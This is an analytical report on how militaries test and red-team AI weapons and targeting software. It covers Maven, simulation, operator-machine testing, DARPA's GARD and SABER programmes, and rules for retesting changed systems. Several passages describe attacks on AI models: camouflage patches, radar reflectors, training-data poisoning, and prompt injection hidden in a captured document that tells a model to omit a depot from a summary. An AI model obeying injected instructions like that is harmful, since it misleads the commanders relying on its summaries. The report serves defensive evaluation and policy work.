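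Maven has since spread throughout the US armed forces, but there is still little evidence of how accurate it is. In 2024 the deputy commander of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, an early user, gave the Maven Smart System a grade of "C", according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's work on imagery in 2023, claims "high accuracy" on its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has set formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them from its Maven program. Accreditation is better evidence than one general's grade, but outsiders can't learn from either how well the current models perform in snow.

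Automatic target recognition on board drones has a weaker record. Bateman and Manson discuss attempts to adapt Maven's models for drones that would find Chinese warships. The models sometimes recognised a destroyer, but Manson describes the effort as unsuccessful so far, partly because the software is hard to fit to many types of drone. She also reports that people involved would accept more errors in an area of sea that civilian ships had left than in a city. If so, testers could demand a bound of 1 per cent on the error rate for the city and a looser one for the sea, as long as commanders used the weapon only in the area for which it had passed testing.

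### What simulation can add

Few programmes can afford 2,392 live trials, and none can control the weather on a test day. Simulation reduces both problems. Engineers model the terrain, weather, vehicles and sensor, then feed the simulated sensor data into the weapon's software. Some programmes also build a digital twin, a virtual model of a particular system that engineers update with data from the real one.

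The US Army's test command has built digital models of its vehicle ranges. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the models let them repeat a test far more times than on a physical range and simulate weather that is absent on the day of the test. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports the officials' account but does not compare the simulated results with live ones.

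That comparison is essential because running more simulated trials reduces the uncertainty due to chance but does not correct mistakes in the simulator. For example, the simulator might draw snow as a uniform white layer and leave out the warm patch that an engine makes on a vehicle's roof. A million runs would then give a very precise estimate of how the munition performs in simulated snow, but that estimate could be wrong for real snow.

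To validate a simulator, testers can choose a sample of scenes, record its prediction for each, and then run the same scenes live. They should include scenes in which it predicts a failure, since agreement on easy successes alone is a weak check. The formula for clean records also applies here. If 30 live trials all agree with the predictions, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 9.5 per cent of similar scenes. Its results alone would not justify a claim that a weapon fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

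Simulation is more dependable for finding faults. Testers can search thousands of artificial scenes for those in which the munition goes wrong, then use their few live trials to test the worst of them. A fault that also appears in a live trial is real, even if the simulator was crude.

The National Academies recommend that the Air Force invest in digital twins and in artificial training data for situations where real data are scarce. Both are sensible, but a model trained and tested on images from the same simulator may learn the simulator's quirks and pass the test because of them. Testers could guard against this by using images from a different simulator and some real images that the developers have not seen.

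GAO notes that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, found that the department had no common standards for representing environments and systems digitally. Without such standards, one service will find it hard to judge whether another's simulated snow is good enough for testing its own weapon.

### Testing the operator with the machine

If an operator can reject the munition's choice of target, the failure rate depends on the operator as well as the software. Suppose the model wrongly selects 5 per cent of the ambulances it meets and the operator catches four in five of those errors. Together they would attack 1 per cent of the ambulances. If the operator is tired or has to decide in seconds, and catches only two in five, the rate would triple to 3 per cent.

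Testers cannot safely get these figures by testing the operator and the model separately and multiplying the results. Mud or poor light that causes the model to make errors may also confuse the operator, who is then likely to miss more of those errors than testers would predict from separate tests. The operator may also stop looking carefully if the model is usually right. Kraus quotes an officer who described approving Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

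The published Maven figures compare people with software but don't measure how well the two perform together. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that analysts remain responsible for checking the software's labels. A useful test would have analysts work alone, then with Maven, on similar images and at the pace of a real operation. Analysts with Maven might do better than the 84 per cent that people scored, or worse if they trusted it too much.

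Crews have made fatal mistakes with older automated weapons. On 22 March 2003, two days into the US-led invasion of Iraq, American troops shot down a British Tornado jet with a Patriot missile, killing both crew members. The troops had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile aimed at their air defences, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The Patriot did not use a trained model, but the troops still had little time to decide whether to believe a computer's classification.

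Some errors are hard for a person to catch even with enough time. AI planning tools in an Air Force experiment made subtle mistakes, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather, according to Breaking Defense (2025). A new officer might be more likely than an expert to miss such a mistake and approve the plan. Tests should therefore use people with the same training and experience as the eventual operators, and insert errors into the software's output to measure how many those people catch.

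The National Academies warn that small mismatches between human and computer abilities are hard to anticipate and simulate, which is a strong reason to include real operators in at least some trials. In 2023 a National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard process for measuring how well people and AI work together. The committee recommended measuring this from design until after fielding, including whether users trust a system too much or too little.

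### Bringing testers in early

The number of trials, the simulator and the presence of operators all depend on decisions that a programme makes before testing begins. GAO reviewed eight US weapons programmes, which were not chosen for their use of AI. In nearly half of them, officials had not consulted testers while drawing up the plan for buying the weapon. Air Force testers said that getting data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. For an AI weapon, that delay could leave testers simulating a version that the manufacturer had already replaced.

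Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) point out that many methods for testing machine learning do not suit US defence programmes, because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. A company's own engineers can change the model as they test, whereas government testers may have only the finished product.

More broadly, GAO found that the department's binding test policies for its most expensive kinds of programme mostly do not require early involvement of testers, repeated testing during development, digital twins or regular feedback from users. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The report is indirect evidence about reliability, because GAO was mainly concerned with how quickly weapons reach the troops. But testers who are brought in late will also have less time for trials.

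In November 2025, after GAO had sent its draft to the department, Hegseth ordered a reform of weapons buying that includes modern test facilities and less oversight of testing. Better ranges and simulators could make several thousand trials affordable. Less oversight makes it more important for the contract to specify the permitted failure rate, the test conditions and the number of trials, so that a late programme cannot quietly weaken these requirements.

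## Testing against an adversary

Random trials estimate how often a weapon fails on average, but an enemy does not pick conditions at random. Suppose a loitering munition's model always fails in one condition in a thousand. The chance that 300 random trials all miss that condition is 0.999^300, or about 74 per cent. The munition would probably pass every trial, and testers could correctly claim that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time. But an enemy who found the condition and could reproduce it, perhaps with a certain kind of netting, could make the munition fail every time.

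Running more random trials is an expensive way to find the condition. Testers would need about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it even once, and they might dismiss a single failure as bad luck. Adversarial testers search for the condition deliberately. They use each result to choose the next trial and try things that ordinary scenes never contain.

Human testers can be inventive in ways that a scripted test is unlikely to cover. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, describes a trial by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. Engineers spent six days training a detector on Marines walking around in front of it. Then eight Marines tried to reach it unnoticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir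 tree. The detector caught none of them. The trial involved only one early system and eight Marines, but they fooled it without knowing anything about the model's inner workings.

### Kinds of adversarial test

A rule that only told programmes to "test against an adversary" would let them choose the easiest attack. A requirement can prevent this by naming the kinds of test programmes must run, without explaining how to carry out any attack.

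In physical deception, testers change how a target or its surroundings look, for example with paint, netting or decoys. The effect varies widely. *ARMOR* (2026) tested the detection of cars from the air, using a pattern that behaved like a real object on the car, with limited resolution and reflected light. An unprotected model's detection confidence was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for a model with ordinary extra training and 0.75 for one trained by the paper's own method.

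*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) found a weaker effect at sea. It tested a printable patch meant to hide hostile uncrewed boats from a camera. Even when designed with full knowledge of the camera's model, the patch hid the boat from a small detector in only 6 of 33 images and from a larger one in 8 of 35. It never made a detector label a hostile boat as harmless. Radar would still track a boat that the camera missed, and the mismatch could raise an alarm if the defenders checked for it. Glare and spray raised the miss rate by up to 22 percentage points. Testing attacks on a model alone can therefore overstate or understate the danger to the whole weapon.

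Realistic test material is scarce. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) collected images of 15 types of military vehicle but found camouflaged examples of only seven. It had just 69 images of vehicles under multispectral camouflage, which is designed to hide a vehicle from more than one kind of sensor. A model could recognise all 69 and still have a true error rate of about 4 per cent. Most of the camouflaged images were also close-ups taken from the ground, so they are a poor test of how well a munition would recognise vehicles from the air.

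Sensor interference degrades or falsifies what a sensor receives, for example by jamming satellite navigation or altering a radar echo. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated reflectors that changed how a target looked to an imaging radar. The reflectors fooled the recognition model 69.1 per cent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Field trials would be needed to show whether soldiers could place reflectors well enough to do the same.

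To test for corrupted training data, a team plants altered examples in a copy of the data, then checks whether the developers notice and whether the retrained model misbehaves. The team should never use the original data, because an altered example left there by mistake could be used to train the weapon that troops receive. Adversarial testing should also include cyber intrusions meant to change what the model receives or reports. The Pentagon's separate manual on cyber testing covers other break-ins.

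*AutoPI* (2026) describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model obeys them instead of treating them as data. A captured document might contain a hidden instruction to leave a certain depot out of a summary. False reports can also mislead a model without any hidden instruction. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on 136 military scenarios and scored the quality of their decisions. The best model's score fell from 0.84 to 0.48 when 40 per cent of the intelligence was contradictory. The models tended to choose one version of events arbitrarily and ignore the conflict.

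Tests for prompt injection are relevant to targeting. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports that operators interact with Maven through a language model, Anthropic's Claude. The special American procedures for testing AI exclude such models, so a programme that follows only those procedures could omit these tests.

Testers can also put pressure on the operator through false alarms, too many alerts or too little time. At an exercise in Morocco in May 2026, a US officer told CBS News that his staff had made a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. In October, four driverless vehicles from a DARPA programme searched for targets at Fort Knox, and an operator had to approve a simulated shot. According to OKdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, each detection reached the operator as a cropped image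 of what the robot had seen. A disguise that fools the model may well fool a person who sees only that image.

Too little trust is also a weakness. Test pilots in a DARPA air-combat programme often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. An enemy could exploit such distrust by causing harmless but alarming errors until operators switched the system off.

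### The stages of an exercise

A red-team exercise starts with a threat model, a description of the enemy that the team will play. For the loitering munition, this might be an army with jammers, cheap decoys and a few captured munitions. The description has to include the enemy's aims, because a team that only tries to hide vehicles would miss attacks with other aims. Most enemies want to save their vehicles, but some might want the munition to hit an ambulance, which would turn allies and the public against the army that launched it.

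The organisers then decide how much access the team gets. DARPA's SABER programme, which is building a model red team for battlefield AI, plans to try four levels, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). By the usual definitions, a white-box team can see everything about the model, a grey-box team can see part of it, and a black-box team can only feed the system inputs and watch its outputs. DARPA calls the fourth level hidden-box, which presumably means that the team cannot do even that.

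Rules of engagement specify which systems the red team may attack, which radio frequencies it may jam, who can stop the exercise and how the team must protect what it learns. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) argues that AI red teams should adopt formal rules from cyber red-teaming, partly because the rules make both sides accountable. But strict rules can also hide a weapon's weaknesses. If a test range forbids jamming, the test report should list jamming as untested so that readers don't assume the weapon withstood it.

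Every team has a budget of time, people, money and computing power. Each SABER experiment lasts at least seven days, and DARPA sets no limit on computing in advance but measures how much the team uses. That record matters because surviving a month of attacks is much stronger evidence that a weapon can resist them than surviving one afternoon.

The organisers should define success before the team's first attack. For the munition, they could count separately how often the team hides a real target, draws a strike onto a decoy, draws one onto a protected object, or stops an operator from calling a strike off. If these counts were combined into one score, good results on decoys could conceal bad results on protected objects such as ambulances.

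Averages can be misleading here too. Suppose the team tries three disguises on the same 100 scenes, and each fools the model in ten scenes, with no overlap. The average success rate is 10 per cent, but an enemy who knew which disguise to use in each scene would succeed in 30 per cent of them. For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an early work on testing defences, recommends reporting results for the best attack on each image.

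The report should let someone else repeat each successful attack. It should state the software version, the conditions, the team's access, the number of attempts and the number of successes. It should also record the attacks that failed, because they show how widely the team searched and save the next team from repeating them.

Engineers then try to fix what the team found. They can retrain the model, add a check with another sensor or write a limit into ordinary code. Sinha and colleagues warn that AI systems often contain flaws that nobody can patch. If the munition cannot tell a camouflaged ambulance from a camouflaged armoured carrier, the army may have to forbid its use where ambulances are likely, or leave the choice of target to an operator with better information. The exercise ends with a retest, which should also check that the fix has not made the weapon worse in ordinary conditions.

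### The team's independence and knowledge

A programme can have its weapon red-teamed by its own engineers, another government team or an outside company. Its engineers know the weapon best but share the assumptions that went into it, and they may be reluctant to find a fault that delays their own work. The Federation of American Scientists wants a Defense Department cell to attack AI systems before the department awards a contract, so that testing no longer depends on vendors. A department team would know about classified threats that a vendor does not. It could still face pressure from leaders who want the weapon quickly, so it should report to someone who is not responsible for the programme's schedule.

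The mix of skills on a red team also matters. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises current practice for concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting how models, users and surroundings affect one another. It recommends teams drawn from several fields. For the munition, machine-learning engineers might find a pattern that confuses the camera, and a former drone operator might know when crews stop checking the screen.

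An outside team can have full access and still be independent, and there are good reasons to give it that access. Loitering munitions sometimes crash or fail to explode, so an enemy may recover one and study the model inside. A team without access would spend much of its budget working out what a captured munition would reveal.

The boat experiment gives some idea of how much attackers gain from knowing the camera's model. The patch hid the boats in 18 to 23 per cent of images when the attackers knew the model fully, in 18 to 29 per cent when they knew it partly, and in at most 16.7 per cent when they had no inside knowledge. The rate was only 5 to 8 per cent against a type of detector they had not used to design the patch. Each figure rests on fewer than 40 images, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, partial knowledge seems to have helped about as much as full knowledge,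 so keeping a few details secret may protect a weapon less than its owners hope.

It would be sensible to test a high-risk weapon with two teams. One would have full access and look for the worst faults. The other would know only what an enemy is likely to know, and would show how hard those faults are to find. If an army can use only one team, full access is safer because the test does not depend on guessing correctly what the enemy knows.

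### Why fixes need new attacks

A fix that stops the original attack may do nothing against a slight variation. DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) tried to build machine-learning defences against broad categories of attack. According to DARPA's *GARD*, existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks. DARPA (2021) reported that developers often believed a defence would hold against a range of attacks, then found that minor deviations defeated it.

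The standard remedy is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines as one designed after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. If engineers then change the defence, the next attacker must know about the change as well. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), researchers studied the papers and source code of 13 published defences, looked for weak points and used them to get past the defences. The inventors had already tested these defences, so the main fault lay in their tests. These results are old and concern academic defences, but *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Google researchers, criticises many academic evaluations for still using attacks that do not adapt.

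If the red team hides vehicles from the munition with one kind of netting, and the engineers retrain the model on pictures of that netting, the model will probably pass a retest with the same netting. That result shows only that the model has learned those pictures. The team should also try similar nettings, then study the retrained model and design a new disguise. The defence in *ARMOR*, for example, has a known weak point. The researchers suspect that it relies on features of a car that look different when fast movement blurs the image, so a fair retest would include moving vehicles.

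This process could continue indefinitely, because each fix can prompt another attack. A programme can stop when the attacks that still work take the enemy more effort than they are worth, or when commanders can avoid the conditions in which they work. Making either decision requires figures for the effort behind each attack, which a report that only lists faults does not include.

### The American programmes

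GARD made four tools available to the public:

- Armory, a virtual testbed in which researchers can repeat known attacks against a defence;
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that began outside GARD and that the programme developed further (Japan's guideline also lists it);
- APRICOT, a set of images for testing against physical patches;
- a collection of deliberately broken defences on which evaluators can practise.

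The Defense Department requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. DARPA passed some of the tools to the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The tools let a small team start work quickly, but an enemy can download them too, and resisting the attacks in a public library is weak evidence that a weapon would resist others.

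SABER addresses a different weakness, the lack of evidence from realistic conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. Critics of adversarial testing could take this as a sign that the danger is exaggerated, but attacks might also work better in the field, where an enemy can combine jamming, disguise and intrusion. Only field trials can settle the question, which is the best argument for SABER.

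*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) sets out the design of the programme, which is due to last 24 months. It starts with four months of planning, followed by nine months of attacks on a driverless ground vehicle, nine months of attacks on a drone, and a short final stage for writing up the methods. Each nine-month exercise has four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The red team tries to reduce the ground vehicle's average speed and make the drone fail its mission. Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, lists eight places where an attacker could interfere, including the surroundings, the sensors, the training data and the finished model.

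Bastian scores the team's effectiveness, R, with a formula:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower P means a more damaging attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale. The three weights (θ) add up to one. The aim is to raise R 10 per cent above the first experiment's result in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth.

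The score can improve without the attack doing any more damage. In an invented example with equal weights, an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so P is 0.5, and T and C are both 0.8, which makes R about 1.43. If the team later achieves the same effect with half the time and money, R rises by 62 per cent to about 2.31, which beats the team's final target. An attack that takes less time and money is a real danger, and the score is a reasonable way to manage a research programme. But it is a poor way to decide whether a weapon is ready, and a commander would learn more from seeing damage, time and cost separately.

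A permanent rule could copy some features of SABER. When DARPA judges the red team, it counts bad decisions by a supervising person as well as errors by the machine. The team has to consider a vehicle's several sensors together and can experiment with attacks that are hard to notice. But the programme leaves out language models and does not include fixing the systems it attacks. The red team will share its findings with the systems' owners, but SABER won't show whether they fix the faults.

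The companies got their contracts in 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* lists an award to Lockheed Martin worth up to $4.7 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No results appear to be public yet. DARPA must approve any publication, and participants in the exercises need a secret clearance, so outsiders may never see the detailed findings.

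The Pentagon has tested language models more openly. In a crowdsourced pilot it reported in January 2025, more than 200 clinical staff and health analysts tested three popular models on summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical adviser. They produced over 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases, according to DefenseScoop. An earlier exercise in spring 2024 offered a cash bounty, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

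The pilot is useful evidence that ordinary users can find many problems. The 800 findings were only potential faults, and a larger group would probably have reported more, so the count does not measure danger. The tasks also did not involve weapons. A similar exercise for targeting software would need intelligence analysts with security clearances, who are harder to recruit than doctors.

The department expected the pilot's findings to become standard datasets for judging later products, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). Such datasets are easy to reuse but quickly become less useful. *AutoPI* notes that as models improve, results on a fixed set of prompt injection attacks increasingly reflect the age of the attacks.

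In March 2026 the Pentagon asked for an evaluation system that would include automated red-teaming. Software can try many more attacks than people can and repeat them for every new version. That would suit the department's timetable, because a January 2026 memorandum by Hegseth calls for the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, although approving software for a military network normally takes three to six months, according to Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. But *AutoPI* warns that a test which leaves out a technique can overstate a model's resistance, however well it varies the techniques it includes. A tool designed to alter images would not have tried the cardboard box, so automated attacks should supplement human teams rather than replace them.

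### Judging results without a pass mark

A red team cannot prove that a weapon is safe, but a single successful attack that others can repeat proves that the weapon has a weakness, which the programme can act on before an enemy does. Failed attacks are harder to interpret than random trials. If a weapon completes ten random trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is at most 26 per cent for the conditions they sampled. They can't draw a similar limit from ten failed attacks, because an eleventh might use an idea that nobody has tried. Armies therefore need random trials to estimate ordinary reliability and red teams to look for what an enemy could exploit.

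A list of ways to defeat a weapon is valuable to an enemy, so armies have to protect it. But secrecy also allows a programme to hide a finding, and another programme that uses the same model may never learn of the fault. Armies could address both problems by requiring every report to go to an official outside the programme, who would warn other users of the model. This would not require making the details of an attack public.

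The lack of a pass mark is the most serious practical problem. Courtney, a US Navy officer, notes that each service's test authority decides which adversarial tests a system needs, even when systems pose similar levels of risk. Bastian stated in a 2025 presentation that no organisation in the department had proper guidelines for certifying and employing AI red teams. A programme could therefore hire a weak team for two days and truthfully report that it had completed a red-team exercise.

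Congress ordered some remedies in the fiscal 2026 defence act. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on threats to AI, including prompt injection, model tampering and supply-chain attacks. Section 1533 requires a framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and test procedures. Courtney finds that the services still lack instructions for carrying out these requirements, and proposes making adversarial security tests part of operational testing.

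A single maximum rate of successful attacks would be a poor standard, because the rate depends on the team's skill and access. A skilled team with full access might defeat a good weapon more often than a novice team defeats a bad one. A requirement can instead specify how hard the team tries, how widely it searches and what happens to its findings. The figures in this table are examples for the loitering munition and don't come from any existing rule.

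| Demand | Example | How a programme could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Two teams work for 20 days each, one with full access to the model | Choose unskilled teams |
| Coverage | Teams try every named kind of attack in each main combination of terrain and weather, and list the gaps | Make a feeble attempt and tick the box |
| Closure | For every finding, engineers show a fix that survives an adaptive attack, or a named official restricts the weapon or accepts the risk in writing | Accept too many risks |
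| Stop rule | No fielding while a cheap, repeatable attack can direct the munition at an ambulance | Define "cheap" too narrowly |

Organisers can check a team's skill by planting known faults in a copy of the system. If the team finds only three out of ten, its failure to find anything else is little evidence that the system has no other faults. GARD's broken defences serve a similar purpose in training, and a department that wanted to accredit red teams could start with them.

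Comparing the results of two teams that work separately also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it was equally likely to find any fault, it also found about half of all the faults, so the total is about 30. Together the teams found 25 different faults, so both missed about five. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults and overlook the hard ones. But if the lists hardly overlap, the search is far from complete, and officials have a reason to order more testing before they approve the weapon.

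Closure is probably the most valuable of the four demands because it requires somebody to act on every finding. Effort and coverage only produce information, and the stop rule deals with one kind of attack. Closure would also leave a record of who accepted a known weakness and why. Writing these demands into a directive might not be enough in the United States. Hegseth's January memorandum also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, so supporters who want to protect a rule from a hurried programme would have to get it into law.

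## When a changed system must be tested again

When engineers fix a weapon after a red-team exercise, they create a new version that the earlier tests did not cover. An approval therefore has to name a software version and a use. If an army approves a loitering munition to search open farmland for armoured vehicles, the test evidence no longer applies once engineers replace the model or a commander sends the munition over a city. The ethical principles in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 call for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout the system's life.

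### The clause on modified weapons

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs another one if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that officials approved. The difference must also take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. A broad approval therefore leaves more room for later changes. If officials approved the munition for "armoured vehicles in Europe", for example, engineers could change a good deal without another review. The directive does not define "substantially" or specify who decides whether a difference is substantial.

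The testing requirement is separate from senior review and applies more widely. Once a weapon has been through its initial operational tests, any further change must undergo "appropriate" verification and testing, even if the weapon never needed senior review.

If engineers retrain the munition's target classifier, the model that labels objects, with pictures of snow-covered vehicles, the model's internal numbers change but the code that runs it stays the same. Those numbers determine what the munition attacks, so the clause would be nearly useless if changing them did not count as changing the algorithm. A better way to judge the change is to compare how the old and new versions behave. Both might label 950 of 1,000 scenes correctly but still label 100 scenes differently, if their errors are on different scenes. If the new errors involve ambulances, the change is substantial even though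 the average is the same. Retraining for the same targets in the same place will usually need tests but no new senior review. Adding a new type of vehicle also changes the target set, which makes a review more likely.

Moving the munition from Europe to the Pacific changes nothing inside it. The clause covers operating environments, but it refers to "modified versions" of approved weapons, and a commander could argue that an unaltered munition is not a modified version. Another provision weakens that argument by requiring commanders to use weapons in a manner consistent with their testing and approval. The best reading is that a very different theatre calls for a new review, although the directive should make this explicit. The question will probably come up more often. Officials running Project Agincourt, a Pentagon effort to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, want each theatre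 to build its own mix of weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

If an enemy fields a new heated decoy, the expected countermeasures change even if the weapon itself has not. If testers have already tried similar decoys, a few more trials may be enough. If the decoy exploits something they never considered, the clause appears to require a new senior review. However, it requires the approvals before development and before fielding, which makes little sense for a munition already at the front. It also does not specify whether troops may keep using the munition during the review.

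The clause is weakest when the department replaces the language model in decision-support software. Suppose staff use a program that summarises reports and ranks targets, and one company's model replaces another's. The screens look the same, so operators may trust the new model as much as the old one, even though it makes different mistakes. The same change in an autonomous weapon would clearly be a substantial change of algorithm, but decision-support software seems to fall outside the directive, and so outside the clause.

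Such swaps are becoming easier. In the AI strategy Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) tells programme managers to use modular designs that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity". Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that in May the department increased the number of authorised suppliers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

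### Regression testing

Regression testing means rerunning a fixed set of earlier tests on a new version to check that nothing has got worse. Software can run most of the tests overnight, and the method is good at catching old faults that come back. Programmes should add a test for every fault that a red team finds.

Directive 3000.09 requires testers to check that a change has not degraded critical safety features and to identify any new operating states. An operating state is the weapon's current status, such as searching, tracking or attacking. If an update lets the munition go straight from searching to attacking, it alters the permitted moves between states, and the director of operational testing may order a new test of the whole system. Retraining the classifier leaves the states and moves unchanged, although the munition may now attack different objects. The directive's broader duty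 to test "any further changes" is therefore important, because a programme that looked only for new states would miss the retraining.

A fixed test set can reveal only the kinds of fault that its designers thought of, and it will not contain decoys introduced after it was made. Small sets also miss rare faults. If an update raises the rate at which the munition mistakes ambulances for targets from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a set of 100 ambulance scenes has a 37 per cent chance of showing no mistakes. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so testers have to run each test repeatedly.

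The test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Engineers see which scenes a version fails and correct those failures, so after ten releases the model may perform better on the test than it would on the battlefield. Testers can slow this down by keeping some scenes secret and replacing others regularly, but every replacement makes it harder to compare new versions with old ones.

Comparing two versions directly can save live trials. Both process the same recorded sensor data, and testers count the scenes in which their answers differ. The new version can fail only in a scene where the old one also failed or where the two differ, so:

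new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose the old version completes 299 live trials without a failure, which puts its failure rate below 1 per cent. The two versions also agree on all of 2,995 recorded scenes, which puts their rate of disagreement below 0.1 per cent. The new version's failure rate is then below 1.1 per cent. Each of the two limits holds with 95 per cent confidence, so the combined limit holds with at least 90 per cent. If the versions disagree on 60 of the scenes, the combined limit rises to about 3.5 per cent. Testers would then examine those 60 scenes, and may find that the new version did better in some of them. The method works only if the recordings and the live trials come from similar conditions, and it does not show how operators will react to the new version.

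### Systems that learn in the field

Some systems can keep learning after deployment. If the model in a reusable drone adjusts its parameters after each mission, 100 identical drones may become 100 versions with different faults. An enemy could also influence the learning by showing the drones misleading examples. Directive 3000.09 does not forbid learning after deployment, but nobody could realistically test every change between missions.

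The simplest solution is to freeze the model before release. The drones can still record data, but the model does not learn from it. The test evidence therefore still applies to the software, though the model becomes outdated as the enemy changes its vehicles and disguises.

Approving updates in batches is a reasonable compromise. Units send their recordings to a central team, which removes suspicious examples, retrains one model, tests it and releases the same version to everyone. This delays corrections, so dangerous faults need a faster process. If the army starts a new batch every eight weeks and testing takes two, troops who discover a fault will wait about six weeks on average for the correction.

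### Approving changes in advance

An army could also approve a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through a "predetermined change control plan". Normally, a manufacturer must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the FDA authorise a plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

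In its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a list of the specific changes planned, a protocol and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users. For example, a company whose program detects bleeding in brain scans might get permission to retrain it for new scanners, but under the plan it could release only updates that still find an agreed share of bleeds. The company would need a new application to teach the program to find tumours as well, because that would change the intended use.

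Directive 3000.09 contains no such procedure, but its wording would allow one. It requires a new senior review only if a change falls outside the earlier approval, so officials could list permitted changes in that approval. The examples below are for the loitering munition and do not come from any existing rule.

| Part of the weapon or its use | Change that the plan could permit | Change that would need new approval |
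|---|---|---|
| Training data | More images of the same vehicles, if errors on ambulances do not rise | Any new type of target |
| Confidence score needed to attack | A higher score | A lower score |
| Area of use | A smaller area within the tested envelope | New terrain or a new climate |
| Defence against decoys | Retraining that survives a new attack by the red team | Removing a check by another sensor or by the operator |

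Changes that make this munition more cautious need less testing because the likely downside is a missed target. The same rule would be bad for an interceptor that defends a base, since people may die if it fires late or not at all.

The comparison with medicine has limits. An enemy will study an updated munition and look for new weaknesses, a problem that software for detecting brain bleeds does not face. Pass marks set a year earlier may then be based on an outdated threat. Hospitals can often confirm a diagnosis later through further scans or surgery, but an army may never find out what it hit in enemy territory. The FDA is also independent of the manufacturer, while a defence ministry would be approving a plan for its own weapon. Short expiry dates and new adversarial tests for each update would help with the changing threat, but they would not make the approval independent.

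### The goal of new models within 30 days

Hegseth's January strategy directs the department's chief AI office to agree on a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". Deployment at that speed becomes a primary criterion for buying models. By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in the government's Top Secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The strategy does not require every new model to be put into use within a month. It also concerns frontier models rather than the classifier inside a munition, but one of its projects would develop AI agents for tasks up to and including "kill chain execution".

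The strategy also calls for eliminating "blockers" to several activities, including testing and certification. The same sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth sees some of the testing itself as an obstacle, though "blockers" could also mean obstacles to testing. He adds that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

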